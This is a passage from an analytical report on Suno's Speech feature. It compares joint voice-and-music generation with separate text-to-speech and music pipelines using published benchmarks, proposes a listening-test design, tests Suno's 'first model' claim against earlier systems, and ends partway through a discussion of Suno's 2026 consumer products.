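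When YuE was given all the lyrics at the beginning, their influence faded as the song went on, which would also be a problem for long stories. The fading started after about 3,000 audio tokens (about 30 seconds, at two tokens per frame). By 6,000 tokens, or about 60 seconds, the model had stopped following the lyrics, even though it could take in 16,000 tokens. A larger window alone didn't help. The developers solved the problem by dividing songs into sections, mostly shorter than 30 seconds, and repeating the relevant lyrics just before the audio of each section. A story generator could do the same with paragraphs.

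### Joint generation and probability

It may seem obvious that a model that makes both sounds together will fit them to each other better than two separate tools. Probability theory supports a narrower conclusion. Let v be the complete voice recording, m the complete music and c the prompt, meaning the script and any description. The probability that a certain voice and certain music go together is

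p(v, m | c) = p(v | c) × p(m | v, c)

The probability of the voice and music together, given the prompt, is the probability of the voice given the prompt multiplied by the probability of the music given both the voice and the prompt. This basic rule of probability holds for any recording, however it was made.

A pipeline that makes the music without any information about the voice replaces the last term with p(m | c). Suppose that half of all good recordings of the fox story have a slow narrator over a sparse piano, and the other half have a lively narrator over a busy piano. The three methods would then produce the following results:

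| Combination | Ideal joint model | Music made without the voice | Music made for the finished voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow voice, sparse piano | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Slow voice, busy piano | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Lively voice, sparse piano | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Lively voice, busy piano | 50% | 25% | 50% |

When the music model generates the piano part without any information about the voice, half of the tracks are mismatched, even though every voice and every piano part is fine by itself. A music model that receives the finished voice as input can match the ideal joint model exactly. So in theory, generating one sound before the other doesn't make the tracks worse, as long as the second model receives the first sound.

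A better prompt can supply some of that information. If the parent asks for a slow narrator and a sparse piano, the mismatches disappear even when the two models have no contact. The remaining loss is what statisticians call the conditional mutual information, the average of

log2 [p(v, m | c) / (p(v | c) × p(m | c))]

It measures how much information the voice gives about the right music beyond what the prompt specifies. In the example, it is 1 bit with the vague prompt, because log2(0.5 / 0.25) = 1, and zero with the detailed one. Real prompts fall in between, because a parent can specify the tempo but not exactly when the narrator takes a breath.

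Many pipelines also give the music model some information about the voice. WavJourney, for example, provides the length of the narration but nothing about its pauses or tone. Some song generators use the finished vocals themselves to compose the accompaniment. Liu and colleagues cite Melodist and MelodyLM as examples and object that such systems are cumbersome to train and run. The formula does not address this practical objection.

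The rule also works in the opposite order, with the music first and the voice made to fit it:

p(v, m | c) = p(m | c) × p(v | m, c)

SongGen alternated the two streams and got better results when the accompaniment token came before the voice token in each frame. Perfect models would do equally well with either order, so the advantage must have come from what is easier for a real model to learn with limited data and training. The case for joint generation also rests on what is easier to learn.

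One practical advantage of a joint model is that it learns the voice from recordings of people speaking over music. An ordinary text-to-speech model learns mostly from speech alone, so its estimate of p(v | c) in the formula is slightly wrong. Its narrator may never leave a gap long enough for the piano to add anything, and a music model that receives the finished voice cannot insert one. A joint model can also learn suitable volume levels from its training recordings, so the user does not have to set up ducking.

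A pipeline has practical advantages too. Its developers can train the voice model on speech and the music model on music, and both are easier to find than clean, transcribed recordings of speech with music. Neither model has to divide its capacity between two tasks, and a loud piano cannot make the text-to-speech model say the words less accurately.

A pipeline that starts with the voice also has the exact time of every word before it makes the music. A model that generates both sounds frame by frame has the script, but it has not yet determined when the narrator will reach each line. This is a disadvantage when the music has to anticipate the story, such as when tense strings must start several seconds before a shadow lunges from a closet. LeVo's short delay gives it some information about what comes next, but only from its own plan.

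## Does joint generation sound better than a pipeline?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled test of Speech, so there is no direct evidence that it sounds better than a pipeline. In the closest experiment on a similar model, listeners preferred joint generation. But the pipeline it was compared with was weak, and listeners may have preferred joint generation for reasons other than how well the voice and music fit together.

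### Reviews of Speech since October 2026

Suno supports its case for Speech with examples. Brody offers a video and a list of things that staff enjoyed making, but no listening test, error rate or comparison with another tool. Even if the examples were chosen honestly, they can't show how often the model produces bad tracks.

The only hands-on test with a public result is the Dutch one by Hans at Digimuziek, which went badly. He doesn't explain whether the narrator mispronounced words, skipped some or clashed with the music. He also doesn't say how many attempts he made, and he didn't try the same text in another tool. A pipeline with a voice model trained mostly on English would probably have done badly too, so the result is very weak evidence about joint generation.

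Hans adds that many Suno users complain about the quality of v6 and preferred the earlier models. Those complaints concern songs, not Speech.

### How word error rate works

Researchers who test generated speech usually report the word error rate, which they calculate by comparing the script with a transcript from speech recognition software. Suppose the script reads "The fox shut his eyes but sleep would not come", and the transcript reads "The box shut his eyes but sleep would come now". "Box" has replaced "fox", "not" is missing and "now" is extra. Three errors in ten words make a rate of 30%. Every error counts the same, although "box" is a minor slip and the missing "not" reverses the meaning. The rate can exceed 100% if the narrator adds enough words.

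The speech recognition software makes some of the errors itself. If the narrator clearly said "fox" and the software transcribed "box", the error still counts against the narrator. *Dasheng AudioGen* (2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaomi, includes a test on audiobook sentences in which human readers had an error rate of 2.82% and a synthetic voice, Qwen3-TTS, had a rate of 2.15%. The synthetic voice may simply have been easier to transcribe.

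Music makes this worse because a loud sound can hide, or mask, a quieter one at a similar pitch. A piano chord or a drum can cover the brief, quiet first sound that distinguishes "fox" from "box". A parent listening to the story can guess the word from context. Recognition software also uses context, but on complicated audio it sometimes outputs words that nobody said, and the Dasheng researchers chose their recognizer partly to reduce this. A higher error rate after mixing can therefore mean that the narrator is harder to hear, that the software handles mixed audio poorly, or both.

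### One model against a pipeline

The Dasheng paper also contains the closest published comparison to a test of Suno Speech. It describes a joint model that generates speech, music and sound effects together in a 10-second clip. The prompt has separate fields for the script, the voice, the music and the acoustic surroundings. The training data was about 77,000 hours of audio, a quarter of which combined speech with music and had no sound effects.

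For the pipeline, they used Qwen3-TTS for the voice, MusicGen for the music and a third model for any sound effects. Software started all the tracks at the same moment and mixed them. The authors describe no ducking, and the music model received a description of the music but not the finished voice. On 2,620 English examples of speech with music, the results were:

| System | Word error rate | Predicted speech quality (higher is better) | Distance from real recordings (lower is better) |
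|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, voice only | 15.60% | 3.49 | 10.20 |
| Pipeline | 24.31% | 2.26 | 9.55 |
| Joint model | 21.96% | 2.72 | 1.70 |

The joint model's word error rate was 2.35 points lower than the pipeline's. However, the pipeline's voice was fairly accurate before the music was added. Mixing seems to have raised its error rate by almost 9 points, though the versions with and without music used slightly different voice prompts, which may explain part of the rise. Ducking, which lowers the music while the voice speaks, would have to recover only about a quarter of those 9 points for the pipeline to match the joint model. When the scenes also included sound effects, the pipeline's error rate reached 62.14%, against 28.98% for the joint model, which is another sign that the mix was making the voice hard to hear.

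All of these rates are high for modern speech synthesis, probably partly because of the scripts. The paper's examples include transcripts of 10-second excerpts that start mid-sentence, which are awkward to read aloud and to recognize.

Twenty audio professionals also each rated 35 sets of three clips: one from the joint model, one from the pipeline and one real recording. Five of each listener's sets combined speech with music, for a total of 100 across all listeners. The professionals rated the joint model significantly higher than the pipeline for overall quality. They did not rate real recordings significantly higher than the joint model, but with so few clips per listener, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

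The professionals also significantly preferred the joint model for speech without music, even though the pipeline had nothing to mix and got more words right (an error rate of 13.14%, against 22.96%). So at least part of the preference must come from something other than generating the voice and music together. The instructions told listeners to treat realism as a core criterion and to reward clips that sounded like real-world recordings. Qwen3-TTS produces a clean studio voice, which someone making a bedtime story would usually want, while the joint model had learned from recordings with room echo and background noise.

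*Movie Gen* (2024), an older paper from Meta, compared ways of adding sound effects and music to silent video clips, with mixed results. One existing system did better when it generated the effects and music separately than when it generated them together, but both versions lost to Meta's own model, which generates the two jointly. The quality of the models seems to have mattered more than the choice between one model and two. The paper also tested a commercial music generator that accepted only text, and noted that it couldn't follow changes of scene or mood in a video it never received. Similarly, a music model that never receives the narration can't follow changes of scene or mood in it.

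*UmbraTTS* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2025) reports that a joint model for speech and environmental sound significantly outperformed existing systems. This result supports joint generation for realistic scenes more than for music, because traffic or rain behind a speaker does not have to follow the story as a soundtrack does.

Jamulkar and Hazra draw the opposite conclusion from their pipeline for stories, arguing that good sound design for a narrative requires a planner and specialized tools instead of one large model. Their system is evidence that separate tools can place a sound on the right word, but it is much weaker evidence that a single model can't do the same.

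### One stream or two in song generators

Experiments on song generators are better controlled, because researchers can change one part of a model and leave the rest alone. But these experiments compare different kinds of joint generation, and none includes a good pipeline.

Liu and colleagues tested several versions of SongGen on 326 song descriptions with lyrics, generating each song five times. They counted errors by phoneme rather than by word. For the listening test, they picked 36 samples at random, and 20 people rated each one from 1 to 5. The "harmony" score measures how well the voice and accompaniment fit together, especially in timing.

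| Version | Phoneme error rate | Vocal quality | Harmony | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed stream | 51.84% | 3.55 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| One mixed stream, with extra training on the voice | 40.58% | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Two streams, nearly in step | 47.00% | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.40 |
| Two streams, alternating | 39.46% | 4.15 | 3.82 | 3.95 |
| Suno's song generator | not measured | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.28 |
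| Real songs | not measured | 4.49 | 4.47 | 4.57 |

The basic mixed stream makes the most errors, as one would expect if the accompaniment interferes with generating the voice. Extra training on the voice lowers its error by 11 points, making it about as clear as the alternating streams, with a better harmony score. But all these versions had a three-second sample of the singer's voice to imitate. Suno's instructions for Speech don't describe a voice sample, so the comparison without one is more relevant. There, the harmony scores were 3.87 for the mixed stream and 3.83 for the alternating streams, a difference too small to be meaningful with 36 samples.

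The choice of codec made a larger difference than the number of streams. After the first stage of training, SongGen had a phoneme error rate of 43.34% with its usual codec, which also captures some of the meaning of a sound, and 60.67% with EnCodec, the codec that Suno used in Bark. A poor result from one joint model may therefore be due to its codec rather than to joint generation.

Suno's harmony score is the closest thing to an independent rating of how well the company's models match a voice to music, and it is only slightly below the score for real songs. The paper does not identify the Suno version, which dates from early 2025 at the latest. Suno did much worse at following the detailed descriptions, scoring 3.31 out of 5 against 3.87 for SongGen's alternating streams. If the newer model still has this weakness, a user who asks Speech for a particular accent over a particular kind of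 piano might run into it.

Lei and colleagues report that LeVo, which predicts a mixed stream and then separate ones, beat versions that predicted only the mixed stream or only the separate ones. *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of songs from LeVo's successor and other systems on overall musicality, melody, arrangement, structure, and the sound quality of the voice and of the instruments. The new model beat every open-source rival on all six and came close to leading commercial systems on several. None of the six ratings directly measures how well the voice and accompaniment fit together.

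### From singing to narration

Speech and singing have enough in common for a model to learn one partly from the other. *InstructAudio* (2025) cites an earlier model, Vevo2, as evidence that speech recordings can improve generated singing and that the expressiveness of singing can improve text-to-speech. In *UniSonate*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on speech, music and sound effects, and found that it had more expressive prosody and more coherent structure than models trained on a single task. These findings about varied training are encouraging for a music company that moves into narration, but they do not show that a narrator and a piano sound better when a model generates them at the same time.

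Speech models also don't always transfer well to singing. When Liu and colleagues retrained Parler-TTS, a text-to-speech model, on their song data, it had a phoneme error rate of 58.61% and scored only 2.35 for harmony. Adapting a song generator to speech may be easier, since a narrator doesn't need to hold a note, but nobody seems to have tested this on a generator like Suno's.

The results on intelligibility probably apply to speech in direction but not in size. A model that learns from mixed recordings has to pick out the words from everything else, whether someone sings or speaks them. But singers stretch vowels and compete with a full band. Recognition software also handles singing poorly, so Liu and colleagues warn that their error rates are higher than the true ones. A 40% error rate for songs therefore does not mean that a narrator would get 40% of sounds wrong.

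Harmony scores apply less well to narration, because a narrator doesn't have to keep to a beat. The music still has to fit the narration over longer stretches, such as in whether it becomes tense before the fox in the story hears a noise.

### Better timing against harder corrections

Joint generation is attractive mainly because the music can follow the voice without any work by the user. None of these experiments tests this on a story. The Dasheng clips last 10 seconds and the SongGen clips at most 30, which is barely enough for one change of mood.

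A joint model could also give users some control over timing. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates speech with background sound and lets users specify the order and relative timing of sound events in the prompt. Suno does not mention an equivalent for Speech.

The most obvious drawback of joint generation is wrong words. The Dasheng researchers trained versions of their model on clean audiobook speech and on mixed recordings, then tested both on audiobook sentences. Training on mixed recordings instead of clean speech raised the word error rate from 6.4% to 32.9% with an ordinary compressed representation of sound, but lowered it slightly, from 12.2% to 10.77%, with a richer representation that also captures meaning. So mixed audio doesn't have to make the words less accurate, but even the better version's error rate was well above Qwen3-TTS's 2.15%.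 The researchers attribute this gap to their model's fixed 10-second length, which cuts off long sentences. They had already excluded recordings longer than 10 seconds, so this probably explains only part of it.

Developers can also train a joint model to avoid wrong words. For LeVo, Lei and colleagues generated songs from 20,000 sets of lyrics and used speech recognition to find pairs of songs with very different numbers of phoneme errors. They trained the model to favor the more accurate song in each pair. This makes errors rarer, but users still have to fix any that remain.

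Voice drift is harder to assess. SongGen's listeners rated how closely the singer resembled the reference voice, and its two best versions scored 4.04 and 3.93, against 4.58 for real songs. That rating doesn't measure consistency over time, and a voice that stays steady for 30 seconds may still change over ten minutes. Text-to-speech voices can drift too, but a pipeline can restart each paragraph with the same named voice.

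Correcting a mistake is where the two methods differ most. Take a ten-minute story with 100 sentences, and suppose that each sentence has a 99% chance of coming out right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole track is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A parent who can only regenerate the whole track would need about 2.7 attempts on average (1 / 0.37). With a pipeline, the parent regenerates only the bad sentences and needs about 101 sentences in total, barely more than the story contains. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right, the averages rise to about 169 complete tracks or, with a pipeline, 105 sentences. These percentages are invented, and few parents insist on perfection. The difference hardly matters for a 20-second joke, where regenerating the track may be part of the fun, but it could decide which tool is usable for a long story or an audiobook.

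### Stem separation and editing by instruction

A defender of joint generation can argue that users no longer have to regenerate a whole track to change one part of it. Software can split the finished track into stems, and newer models can edit part of a recording from a request in ordinary language. Suno offers both for songs (one sample request in v6 is to have a gospel choir sing the chorus), but it has not announced either for Speech tracks.

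Stem separation would solve some problems well, such as a piano that is too loud. Studio 2.0 can rebalance the stems with tools such as volume automation and sidechain compression, which can turn the piano down whenever the narrator speaks. A Premier subscriber could probably load a Speech track into Studio as an ordinary audio file, though Suno does not describe doing so. Other companies' separation software might also work, since it only needs the recording.

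Replacing a word is harder. Suppose the narrator calls the fox "Felix" and the child's fox is named "Phoebe". After splitting the track, the parent needs a new recording of "Phoebe" in the same voice, but Suno doesn't say whether a user can ask for the same Speech narrator again. The new name may also take longer to say, which would put the rest of the sentence out of time with the piano. If the separated piano still contains a faint trace of "Felix", it will be audible under the new name. Suno describes its latest song stems as free from artifacts, but it has published no test on a narrator over soft piano.

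Editing by instruction would be a better way to correct the wrong name, if the model keeps the voice and changes the music only where it has to. If Suno brought v6's lyric editing to Speech, most of the work of fixing a line would disappear, and much of the arithmetic above would no longer apply. How often the edit works and whether it introduces a new mistake nearby would still matter.

Another solution is to build a joint model that never fully merges the sounds. *SketchSong* (2026) extends LeVo's design so that the model plans a mixed song and then produces four separate tracks, for vocals, bass, drums and other instruments. Glazer and colleagues' UmbraTTS gives users fine control over the background volume. Editing is therefore difficult when a system delivers only a finished mix, which joint generation doesn't require. As far as Suno has disclosed, though, Speech users get only a finished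 mix.

### A blind test

A fair test would give Speech and a pipeline the same scripts, and give the pipeline's music model the finished voice. Otherwise Speech might win only because the pipeline lacked information, as the Dasheng pipeline did. The scripts should include bedtime stories, meditations and pep talks, and some should run for ten minutes, if Speech can produce tracks that long. To prevent cherry-picking, the testers should use the first result from each system.

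Voice quality is a complication. If the pipeline has a more pleasant narrator, it could win even when its music fits badly. Four versions of each script would help separate the possible causes:

| Version | Voice | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | From a Speech track | From the same Speech track |
| Swapped | From the same Speech track | From another Speech track with the same prompt |
| Informed pipeline | Text-to-speech | Made for the finished voice |
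| Uninformed pipeline | The same text-to-speech recording | Made from the prompt alone |

The swapped version has the same narrator and the same kind of music as the joint one, but the music was made for a different reading. If listeners can't tell which is which, the fit Speech is supposed to provide isn't audible. Making the swapped version requires stem separation, which can damage the sound, so the testers should also split and reassemble the joint version. Both pipelines should use ducking.

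All the tracks should have the same overall loudness, because listeners tend to prefer the louder of two similar recordings. In the main test, each system should set its own balance between voice and music, since a good balance is part of what Speech is supposed to provide. The testers could then repeat part of the test with the same gap between voice and music in every track, such as the 10 loudness units that Torcoli and colleagues recommend, to find out whether timing and mood matter apart from balance.

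Listeners should hear the versions in random order, without knowing which system made each one, and choose the one they would rather play again. A separate group should type out what the narrator says, so that the test doesn't rely on speech recognition. Some listeners should be older, because older people often find speech over music harder to follow.

A listening test needs about 200 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Several ratings from one listener, or of one script, are not independent, so the real number would be higher. A few dozen scripts would be better than five.

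If listeners prefer Speech to the uninformed pipeline but not to the informed one, the advantage comes from giving the music model the voice, which a pipeline can also do. If Speech also beats the informed pipeline, and the joint version beats the swapped one, Suno would have good evidence that generating voice and music together improves the result. The testers should then ask users to correct one wrong name in each track and record how long it takes, because a parent may prefer a slightly worse soundtrack to a story with the wrong name in it.

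## Is Speech the first model of its kind?

Suno's claim that Speech is the first model of its kind is not true as worded. Song generators, including Suno's own, already make a voice and music together, and several models from the first seven months of 2026 could put a user's script over music the user had specified. The much narrower claim that Speech is the first such feature in a consumer song-making service may still be true.

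### Suno's two wordings

In the launch post, Brody calls Speech the first audio model to generate "voice and music together as one cohesive track". In its release note, Suno calls it the first model to create "a speech and its soundtrack together, in one take".

Brody surely meant a speaking voice, since the rest of his post is about spoken audio, but his wording, read literally, also covers models that generate singing and its accompaniment together. Suno has offered one since 2023, and SongGen, YuE and LeVo, all from 2025, are others.

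The release note uses "a speech" instead of Brody's "voice", so it excludes songs. But it also omits the word "audio", so unlike Brody's wording, it doesn't exclude video models that generate sound. "Soundtrack" is ambiguous because it can mean music alone or include rain, traffic and footsteps. Suno's examples, soft piano and stadium drums, suggest that it means music.

"In one take" also needs a definition, because most of these systems contain several neural networks; Bark, for example, runs three in sequence. The phrase can reasonably mean that one trained system generates both the voice and the music, rather than separate speech and music tools. This definition excludes WavJourney and the other pipelines, even though their users also get a finished track from one request.

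### Speech with little control over the music

Suno's own Bark could already generate speech and music together in one audio track in April 2023, which counts against calling Speech the first model of its kind. But Bark's users had no reliable way to get a specific kind of music under a narrator, such as slow solo piano.

*VoiceLDM* (Lee, Yeon and colleagues, 2023) gave users more control over the background. The model takes two prompts, one with the words to speak and one that describes the sound. Earlier models that generated audio from a description often produced babble when asked for a man speaking in a cathedral. VoiceLDM can generate 10-second clips of the user's words spoken in that setting.

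VoiceLDM is a diffusion model. At each step, it estimates the remaining noise four times: with both prompts, with each prompt alone and with neither. The software then combines the estimates:

both + d × (description only − neither) + w × (words only − neither)

where d and w set how strongly each prompt steers the result. With d fixed at 7, Lee and colleagues raised w from 5 to 9. The word error rate fell from 17.67% to 12.65%, but the clips matched their descriptions less well, with a similarity score of 0.175 instead of 0.198. A user can therefore favor clear words or a faithful background, but a single description has to cover the speaker and everything else in the scene.

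Lee and colleagues mention sound effects, singing and whispering among VoiceLDM's outputs, but they didn't test a narrator over music. The model may well have been able to produce that, because its training data included AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips, many of which contain music. VoiceLDM is a clear precedent for generating speech and its surroundings together, but only a possible one for Suno's narrower claim.

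Microsoft's VibeVoice sometimes added unrequested music. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns a script and a sample of each voice into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. It follows the script closely. On eight long conversations, the larger version had a word error rate of 1.29% or 1.95%, depending on the speech recognizer. The report says the model does not handle music, but The Decoder pointed out in *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* that some of Microsoft's demos have background music.

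VibeVoice did generate speech and music together, although its developers didn't build music in as a feature. The model presumably picked it up from training recordings that contained some. Users can't directly switch the music on or off. Whether it appears depends on the text and the voice sample, and it is more likely if the sample has music in it, so a parent who recorded a sample with the radio on might get an unwanted soundtrack. A user who wanted music behind a bedtime story could hardly rely on VibeVoice to provide it.

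Boson AI's Higgs Audio V2 is a stronger precedent because its developers presented the music as an ability of the model. It was available by August 2025, when Peng and colleagues included it in their listening tests, more than a year before Speech. The model has since been renamed, and its documentation, *Higgs TTS 2*, lists "simultaneous generation of speech and background music" among abilities rarely seen in previous systems. Boson AI trained the model on more than 10 million hours of audio and did not later fine-tune it for particular tasks.

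A Higgs user supplies the script and either a recording of a voice or a short description of the speaker. Control over the music is much cruder. The code of an online demo, visible in zachzzc's *Fix example*, uses a tag in the script to add music. According to a note beside the example, the feature is experimental and may take several tries. Still, when it works, one model creates a speech and its soundtrack in one take, and Suno's narrower wording does not require the model to do so reliably.

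Google's Veo 3, also from 2025, generates dialogue and other sound along with video. Users can write the lines into the prompt and describe the speaker and the background sound. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance's more recent Seedance 2.0 produces dialogue, sound effects and background audio at the same time as the picture, within one system.

Brody's phrase "first audio model" excludes video models, but the release note's "first model" does not. Video models are fairly weak counterexamples, because a character's line in a film scene isn't quite a speech, and a short clip can't fit a bedtime story. But someone could ask one for a clip of a poet reading four lines over a cello, then keep only the sound.

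### Models that take a script and a description of the music

The closest matches to Speech are from 2026. *Ming-Omni-TTS*, from inclusionAI, an AI group at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, presents ten samples of speech with music. For each one, the user supplies a script and a voice recording, then specifies the genre, mood, main instrument and theme of the music. Some of the samples would fit among Suno's own suggestions for Speech. In one, a voice urges the listener to sprint for the finish over electronic dance music with synthetic brass. In another, a voice wishes someone a happy birthday over disco drums.

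The user also sets how much louder the voice is than the music. All ten samples use a gap of 5 decibels, which gives the voice about three times the power of the music (10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2). This is well below the gap of 10 loudness units suggested by listening tests for television, though louder music is probably more acceptable in a birthday greeting than in a documentary. The scripts are only a sentence or two long, so the samples don't show whether the model could sustain a soundtrack through a whole story.

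inclusionAI has its own claim to be first. It describes Ming-Omni-TTS as the industry's first autoregressive model to generate speech, ambient sound and music jointly in a single channel. Higgs makes this somewhat doubtful, since it also generates audio autoregressively and can combine speech with music. The post is undated, but it is probably from about the same time as *Ming-flash-omni 2.0* (2026), the documentation for a larger model with the same single-channel feature. That model came out on February 11, 2026, nearly eight months before Speech. In October, the Chinese site IT之家 used the phrase "industry's first" again, this time in its headline about Suno.

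*Dasheng AudioGen* claims more cautiously that its model is, to the best of its researchers' knowledge, the first non-autoregressive model explicitly designed and evaluated for clips that combine intelligible speech, music and sound effects. It qualifies the claim partly because an autoregressive model, BagPiper, had already generated mixed audio. BagPiper needs a description of about 500 words for a 10-second clip, about 20 times as many words as a narrator speaks in that time.

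A Dasheng user can fill in the fields for the script, voice and music by hand, or have a language model do it from a short description. Having a separate field for the script makes the spoken words much more accurate. A version trained with only one general description had a word error rate of 52.0% on audiobook sentences, compared with 10.77% for the version with separate fields. Users can describe the voice only roughly, and the model can't copy a particular speaker. Dasheng meets Suno's narrower wording, though only for 10 seconds at a time.

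The closest match to Speech as a product is ByteDance's Seed Audio 1.0, which ByteDance announced on July 20, 2026, ten weeks before Suno's launch. ByteDance's *From Speech to Audio Creation* (2026) describes one model that generates speech, sound effects, ambience and other parts of a scene "within one unified framework". Scenario's *Seed Audio 1.0* (2026), a guide from a platform that offers the model, also lists background music and says the model generates everything in a single pass, already mixed.

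The user puts the spoken lines in quotation marks and describes the voice, the music and any sound effects in ordinary language. Scenario suggests voices such as a "gravelly 70-year-old grandfather telling a bedtime story", and its examples include a couple talking over jazz piano in Paris and a product announcement over upbeat music. A parent could request the fox story in almost the same way as in Speech, by describing slow solo piano and a low Scottish voice, then adding the story in quotation marks.

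Seed Audio also offers controls that Suno has not announced for Speech. Users can attach up to three voice recordings of 30 seconds each, and can adjust the narrator's speed, pitch and loudness. A multilingual version accepts start and end times for each sentence. When Scenario requested 15 seconds of audio from it, the result lasted 15.05 seconds.

Long stories are harder because a prompt can have at most 3,000 characters. A ten-minute story has about 1,500 words, or roughly 8,000 characters, so the parent would have to split it into at least three parts. Scenario warns that the same description may not produce the same voice twice, and suggests using a clip from a good result as the reference for the next one. The music could still change between parts.

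ByteDance describes a "unified framework," which is a little vaguer than saying that one network generates everything. But Suno has disclosed no more about Speech, so it would be unfair to doubt ByteDance's description and accept Suno's.

StepAudio 3 Gen, from September 2026, is a less clear case. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* describes a feature called "vibe speech", which generates the words, speaking style, atmosphere and background sound jointly. It describes instrumental music as a separate ability, so "background sound" may or may not include a soundtrack.

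### Where the claim holds and where it fails

The table shows how much control each system gives its user. "Tag" means the user can request music but has little control over what kind.

| System | Words | Voice | Music | One model for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno's song models, since 2023 | Typed, but sung | Described or recorded | Described | Yes |
| Bark, April 2023 | Typed, not always followed | Preset | Tag | Yes, in three stages |
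| VoiceLDM, September 2023 | Typed | Described | Not tested with speech | Yes |
| Veo 3, 2025 | Typed | Described | Described with other sound | Yes, along with video |
| Higgs Audio V2, by August 2025 | Typed | Recorded or described | Tag, may take several tries | Yes |
| VibeVoice, August 2025 | Typed | Recorded | No direct control | Yes |
| Ming-Omni-TTS, 2026 | Typed | Recorded | Genre, mood, instrument, theme and level | Yes |
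| Dasheng AudioGen, May 2026 | Typed | Described | Described | Yes |
| Seed Audio 1.0, July 2026 | Typed | Described or recorded | Described | Yes, according to ByteDance |
| Speech, October 2026 | Typed | Described | Described | Yes, according to Suno |

Earlier song generators contradict Brody's claim as worded. Even if "voice" means only a speaking voice, Higgs in 2025 and, more convincingly, the models of 2026 contradict both his claim and the one in the release note.

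Ming-Omni-TTS, Dasheng AudioGen and Seed Audio all let the user control the words, the voice and the music, so adding that requirement doesn't support the claim that Speech was first. Counting only products that customers can use, and not research models, doesn't help the claim much either. Scenario had published its guide to Seed Audio by July 21, before Suno began its month of private testing around the start of September.

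The claim may hold if it means that Suno is the first song-making service for the general public to offer narration and a soundtrack generated together, since no rival appears to have offered this earlier. Speech could also be the first model to generate a long story and a soundtrack of the user's choice in a single pass, since Dasheng AudioGen stops at 10 seconds, Seed Audio limits the length of the prompt, and VibeVoice users can't choose the music. To support this second claim, Suno would have to show how long a Speech track can be.

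## Why is a music company moving into spoken audio?

Suno says it is moving into spoken audio because people enjoy making things and Speech gives them more to make. The company has not explained its commercial reasons, but one is probably that families have more use for bedtime stories than for birthday songs. The main reason to doubt this is that most adults can already read a story aloud, whereas few can write and record a song.

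### What Suno means by "creative entertainment"

Shulman explained the idea most fully in his interview with Sequoia Capital in the spring of 2026. "The entertaining part is being creative," he said, and the result doesn't have to be shared. He compared it to cooking, which people do even though a restaurant would serve them a better meal, because they enjoy both making the food and eating it. He said he also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build small programs that nobody else will ever need.

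Union Square Ventures, which joined Suno's June 2026 funding round, contrasts the company with YouTube and TikTok. It argues that people post on those platforms in the hope of an audience or an income, while Suno's users make music because they enjoy it.

The phrase dates to at least November 2025. TBPN Digest's *AI music is 'come for the gimmick, stay for the joy'* (2025), a summary of an interview with Shulman, describes it as Suno's internal label for people who love music but have never made any. These people were the great majority of users, while professional content creators were only a mid-single-digit percentage. In February 2026, Shulman wrote that "the future of consumer entertainment is creative", according to ChatAI's *Suno Hits 2 Million Subscribers Amid AI Music Boom* (2026).

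Brody joined Suno in November 2024, but he seems to have first used the phrase in public in the Speech announcement. Less than a year earlier, it was a label for amateur music makers. Brody applies it more broadly to "music, a story, or art", which leaves room for narration, and predicts that it will define the next wave of consumer technology.

Brody also writes that Suno's vision has "always extended to other forms of human expression". The evidence for "always" is mixed. Suno released Bark before its songs were well known, but Shulman told Sequoia Capital that one of the company's values is "we're just a music company". He meant this as a warning against building technology for its own sake, so it doesn't rule out narration. Still, when the interviewer asked what was ahead, he talked about making music more social and personal and did not mention speech.

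In the same interview, Shulman recalled that many people had advised the founders against starting a music company, partly because speech technology had so many business uses. They chose music because they kept staying up late to play with it. Speech therefore seems to be a recent extension of the song business rather than part of Suno's original plan, though this is an inference.

### What people are supposed to make

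Most of the uses Brody names for Speech, from bedtime stories to dramatic readings of friends' texts, are for an audience of one or a few people. He presents them as an extension of the songs people already make for birthdays, weddings, worship and inside jokes.

The dramatic readings have the clearest forerunner in songs made from text messages. Suno's page about these songs tells users to take a screenshot of a chat, copy out the words and paste them in as lyrics. *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that such songs became a trend on TikTok in the spring of 2026. Goldman's favorite was a *Hamilton*-style song made from the messages that Sam Altman and Mira Murati exchanged on the day OpenAI fired Altman. In June, *The Next Chapter for Suno* (Shulman, 2026) credited viral trends with helping the app reach first place in the App Store's music category in dozens of countries.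 A dramatic reading starts from the same kind of screenshot. Suno has not said that it hopes to repeat the trend in spoken form, but someone there has very likely thought of it.

Bedtime stories and meditations are less likely to go viral, but people might come back for them more often than for a birthday song, since a child goes to bed every night.

Speech is also slightly at odds with Shulman's views on background music. He told Sequoia Capital that one of Suno's most contrarian decisions was to make songs with lyrics, because a song tells a story and a human voice moves people in a way that background music doesn't. He also wanted music to stop being "forever a background thing". Speech deliberately puts the piano in the background. Shulman could reply that he cared about the story and the voice, and Speech has both.

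### Suno's casual products in 2026

Speech came in the middle of a run of features that take little skill or time:

| 2026 | Feature | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| March | Voices | Records a voice once and uses it to sing on songs |
| June or July | Soccer anthems | Answers four questions about a team and gets a song |
| July | iMessage extension | Makes a song inside a text conversation |
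| August | Voices on phones | Does the same in the mobile app, with a limited free version |
| September | v6 | Starts a song from text, a picture, a video or a voice memo |
| October | Speech | Gets a narrated track with music |
| October to early December | Daily Song Challenge | Makes a song from a new prompt each day |

Suno's iMessage extension lets people make songs in Apple's Messages app, where they already joke with their friends. According to 9to5Mac's *Suno now lets iPhone users generate songs directly in iMessage*, users can type or speak their prompt. The recipient can listen in the conversation and reply with another song.

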